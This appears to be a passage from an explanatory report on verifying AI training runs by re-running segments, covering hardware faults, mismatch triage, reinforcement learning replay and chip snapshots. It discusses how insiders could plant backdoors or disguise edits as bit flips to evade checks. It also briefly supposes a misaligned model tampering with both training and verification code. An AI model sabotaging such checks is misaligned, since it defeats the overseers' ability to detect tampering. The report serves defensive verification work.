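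The tools themselves could still be compromised. Software written independently to give the same bits would be a stronger check, because altering one version would cause a mismatch with the other. The kernels that Yang and colleagues built to match NVIDIA's library are a step in this direction, as are the CPU programs by Cankaya and by Badash and colleagues. The researchers built them to cope with closed libraries and different hardware, but they may be just as useful for detecting compromised software.

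### Faults that look like tampering

A mismatch is also hard to interpret because chips sometimes return a wrong result without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that it could affect their training every one to two weeks (cited in Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026). It caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

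More recent figures from Meta are higher. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent corruption and other numerical faults caused 37 interruptions to training on about 32,000 GPUs, or 5.5% of the total, not counting any faults that went unnoticed. The run had 2.3 interruptions per thousand servers per day. With the usual eight GPUs per server, that is about nine interruptions a day, including one from a numerical fault roughly every other day.

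Unnoticed faults matter more to a verifier, because they remain in the record. At the Gemini rate, a 90-day run divided into 1,000 segments would have between 6 and 13 silent faults. If the trainer repaired none of them and each fell in a different segment, a verifier who re-ran 50 random segments would have a 26% to 49% chance of finding at least one mismatch. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect at least 100 silent errors in a frontier run, which would make a mismatch almost certain. A verifier who failed trainers for any mismatch would therefore fail many honest ones.

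A trainer may not be able to spot errors from the loss curve. In the *TrainSDC* experiments, Xia and colleagues flipped random bits while training two models of about 130 million parameters. Errors in the attention queries and keys barely changed the loss at the time but led to some of the largest differences at the end of training. Errors elsewhere in the forward pass often caused a larger jump in the loss that soon faded.

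### Changes missing from the record

Engineers might also change a long run partway through by lowering the learning rate after a loss spike, skipping a batch or installing a new driver. If the record doesn't include the change, the re-run won't match, even if the segment was trained honestly. The same thing happens if the verifier re-runs a segment a year later with a newer library because nobody kept the old one.

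On large clusters, some changes happen automatically. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole cluster after each one would waste more than half of the training time, so they divide it into groups that each hold a copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group drops out, and training continues on the others with less data per step. The group later rejoins by loading a recent checkpoint and contributing a gradient of zero while it catches up.

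A normal step takes about 20 seconds, so a failure occurs roughly every 54 steps. A segment of 100 steps would usually contain one or two failures. To re-run the segment, the verifier needs a log of which groups contributed to each step. The trainer has to commit to this log before the verifier picks any segments. Otherwise, a dishonest trainer could explain a mismatch by inventing a failure afterwards.

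### Separating a fault from an attack

When a segment fails, the verifier can narrow down the cause in stages:

1. It repeats the segment on several other machines of the same type. If these results differ from one another, the problem is in the verifier's hardware or the training isn't deterministic.
2. If the new results agree with one another but not with the record, it searches the trainer's intermediate hashes for the first step that differs.
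3. It checks that step against the committed logs of restarts, failures and software changes.
4. It works out which server held the altered weights and tests that server.

Using other machines for the re-run is important because a permanently defective chip might make the same mistake both times, so a re-run on that chip could match a wrong result. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent defects, which can alter gradients and weights without causing a crash. A temporary disturbance is unlikely to affect two executions in the same way, and *TrainSDC* uses this to catch errors by computing the queries and keys twice. Other defects come and go. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) lists heat and heavy workloads among the conditions that make faults more likely, so a faulty server may pass a test when it is cool and idle.

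Meta has traced altered weights to a faulty server. In one case, Salpekar and colleagues found that 32 consecutive parameters, out of 2 trillion, had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. They identified the server holding those parameters and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools. They traced all 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers, though the investigations took several hours to several days.

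They also built a tool that runs a short deterministic training job on each server. Every server gets the same data and should produce the same checkpoint after a fixed number of steps, so a server with a different checkpoint is suspect. To make the job deterministic, they turned off FlashAttention's optimisations and the autotuner in NVIDIA's cuDNN library. The tool doesn't repeat segments of the real run, but it is still a good example of a large developer comparing deterministic training results in practice, in this case to find faulty hardware.

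A mismatch traced to a defective server is probably innocent, especially if the same server has caused errors elsewhere. A mismatch with no physical explanation is more worrying, but a one-off physical disturbance may also leave nothing to test. The way the weights changed is only weak evidence of the cause. An enormous jump in neighbouring weights looks like a fault, while small coordinated changes that leave ordinary behaviour intact look like an attack. An attacker who knows this could make an edit look like a flipped bit, although that would limit what the edit could do.

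After a mismatch, the trainer can go back to the last state that passed and repeat the training from there. This removes the change whatever caused it, so the verifier doesn't always have to determine the cause. Repeating the training is practical only if the verifier finds the problem early. In the 90-day run, going back one day means repeating about 1% of the computation. If the mismatch is in segment 412 and turns up after training has finished, the trainer has to repeat 59% of the run. This is a strong argument for checking during training, with independent random draws.

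### Why reinforcement learning is harder to repeat

Pretraining data exist before the run starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers during the run, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each batch therefore depends on the current weights. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, the rest of the answer can change too, along with its score and the weight update.

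Timing can also make a re-run differ from the original. Separate machines usually generate the answers, and the training program may use whichever arrive first, including some written with slightly older weights. The machines also group requests into batches as they arrive, and the size of a batch can affect rounding. DeepSeek's batch-invariant kernels would help with the rounding, and vLLM's instructions for repeating reinforcement learning experiments also address numerical differences. Fixed arithmetic doesn't stop a web search from returning different results later, so if the model uses outside tools during training, a re-run has to take their replies from a record.

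The practical approach is to save everything the model wrote, every tool's reply and every score, along with the version of the weights that produced each answer. The verifier can then treat this record as ordinary training data and re-run the updates. A match shows that the updates follow from the saved answers and scores, but not that the model wrote those answers or that the grader gave those scores. An insider could therefore insert an answer the model never produced.

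To rule this out, the verifier can check a sample of the answers. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability and using a random number to pick one. Suppose it gives "yes" 60%, "no" 30% and "maybe" 10%, and the recorded random number is 0.72. The pick should be "no", which covers the range from 0.6 to 0.9. If the saved answer contains "maybe" instead, something is wrong. A small rounding difference can change the pick only when the random number is very close to a boundary. Because the verifier has the full text, it can compute the probabilities for every token in one pass, which is much faster than generating the answer again.

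The verifier can repeat the grading if a program or another AI model did it, but not if people did. It has to trust the trainer's log of tool replies unless the tool's operator signs the replies.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the protection that a random data order gives against constructed records, because, as Baker and colleagues note, nobody can shuffle data that don't exist yet. They suggest checking that the trainer isn't generating data in a way that would help an attacker, but offer no tested method. This gap matters because reinforcement learning comes late in training, when a planted change is most likely to survive.

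### Three possible verifiers

The value of a match also depends on who does the re-run. The table compares a separate team inside the company, an outside auditor and a rival state.

| | Team in the company | Outside auditor | Rival state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the re-run machines | The company | The auditor, ideally | Both states together |
| Who sees the weights and data | Employees | The auditor's staff, unless the machines hide them | Ideally nobody outside the developer |
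| What senior insiders could override | The draws, the software and the verdict | The auditor's access and the scope of the audit | The developer's entire record |
| Whom the check is most likely to catch | Hackers and junior insiders | Executives as well | A state or company that breaks an agreement |

A team inside the company would be the easiest to set up, because it can use matching GPUs and the weights never leave the company. The team should have its own copy of the software and its own administrators, so that an engineer on the training team would have to compromise two systems instead of one. This separation should also apply to AI systems, because a misaligned model that helps write both the training code and the re-run code could tamper with both.

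Senior leaders are the main weakness of an internal check. They can often override security controls and, as Banerjee and Aarne warn, may be able to influence internal reviews. An executive who wanted a secretly loyal model could have the team skip a segment or blame a mismatch on faulty hardware. Publishing the hashes outside the company and taking the random draws from a public source would make this harder. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend requiring several people to approve a new model before release, with an independent check that it matches the authorised checkpoint.

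One suggestion for testing data filters is to plant examples known to be malicious, and the same method could test re-runs. Someone outside the team doing the re-runs would occasionally alter a copy of a segment and see whether the team reports it. If the team misses the alteration, or reports it and hears nothing back, the company's procedures have a problem.

An outside auditor can report a mismatch without an executive's permission if its contract allows this. It has to control the machines, or at least load its own software onto them, because a company that controls them could display the expected hash regardless of the result. The auditor would also need access to some of the company's most valuable secrets. To protect them, it could work inside the company's data centre or use attested hardware that hides the data from the auditor's staff. Executives could still interfere by delaying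 access, excluding post-training from the audit or poisoning the declared data, none of which would cause a mismatch.

### Re-runs between rival states

If two governments want to check each other's training, neither will accept results from the other's machines or hand over its own weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses re-running parts of declared training in a data centre that both sides trust. The side being checked would bring in its code, data and checkpoints. The centre would repeat the chosen segments and, in principle, report only whether the results matched.

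The developer must be sure that its secrets can't leave such a centre, and the verifier must be sure that nobody can fake the result. Scher and Thiergart suggest combining more secure chips, limits on how much information can leave the building, and on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world. They also stress that re-running requires access to code, which governments might come to guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. A security failure could therefore be more damaging than the violation the centre was meant to detect.

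Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. These are easier to inspect, but slow. In the 90-day run, a segment takes 2.2 hours on the trainer's own cluster. A small cluster with a hundredth of the computing power would need about nine days, if it could reproduce the trainer's order of addition at all. In 90 days it could check about ten segments. That gives a 65% chance of catching a trainer who falsified a tenth of the run, but only a 1% chance of catching one who altered a single segment.

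These odds may be good enough for an arms control agreement. A rival state mostly wants to know how much the other side trained and on what, and breaking limits on either usually affects a large part of a run. A developer worried about a backdoor in its own model needs far more checks, which an internal team can run sooner and at less expense.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that partial re-runs would take one to five years to develop, and a mutually trusted data centre would take one to six years. Baker and colleagues concluded a year later that, without substantial further research, technical checks of this kind could probably be evaded. They recommend combining the checks with methods that need less preparation, such as protecting whistleblowers, interviewing staff and gathering intelligence. These methods could also help with poisoned data, since an employee may know about a plot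 that no re-run would reveal.

### Snapshots taken by the chips

Even a perfect re-run covers only the training that a developer declares. A state could present an honest record of one run and secretly conduct another, or declare a run that differs from the one on its machines. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes having the chips record evidence of what they did.

At random moments, firmware on each chip would briefly pause work and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the developer's storage. It would also hash the copy and store the hash where the developer can't alter it. The timing has to be random because a developer who could predict the next snapshot could load harmless weights just before it. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips, look for signs of physical tampering and collect the hashes. For each hash, the developer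 would have to supply the record of a training run that leads to those weights, and the verifier would re-run parts of it.

The same reasoning as for segments gives the number of inspections needed. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 GPUs and secretly uses as much computation as Google used to train PaLM, a language model from 2022. Spread over 30 days, this would occupy about 990 of the GPUs. If each GPU takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those 990 will have taken at least one in that time. About 0.94% of the developer's GPUs then hold evidence of the run, and the chance that *k* inspections find none is about (1 − 0.0094)ᵏ. Inspecting 245 GPUs a month gives a 90% chance of finding some. For a run with 50 times as much computation, about five inspections would give the same chance.

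Shavit estimated in 2023 that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for training runs roughly four times the size of PaLM's. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors at the time. Monitoring would take more inspectors if the world had more chips, and fewer if the agreement covered only larger runs.

The proposal leaves some difficult problems unsolved. The firmware has to find the weights in memory, although different programs store them in different places. It also has to distinguish AI training from other work, such as climate modelling, that the agreement might exempt. Many older chips lack the security features needed to stop their owners from replacing the firmware. A government also can't trust the firmware if it suspects that the chip's manufacturer is helping the developer.

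Snapshots and re-runs would catch different kinds of cheating. A snapshot ties the declared record to weights that were actually on a chip, which makes it hard to hide a large run or invent one. If the developer made a small edit and included it in the recorded states, the snapshot would still match the record, and only a re-run of the altered segment would expose the edit.
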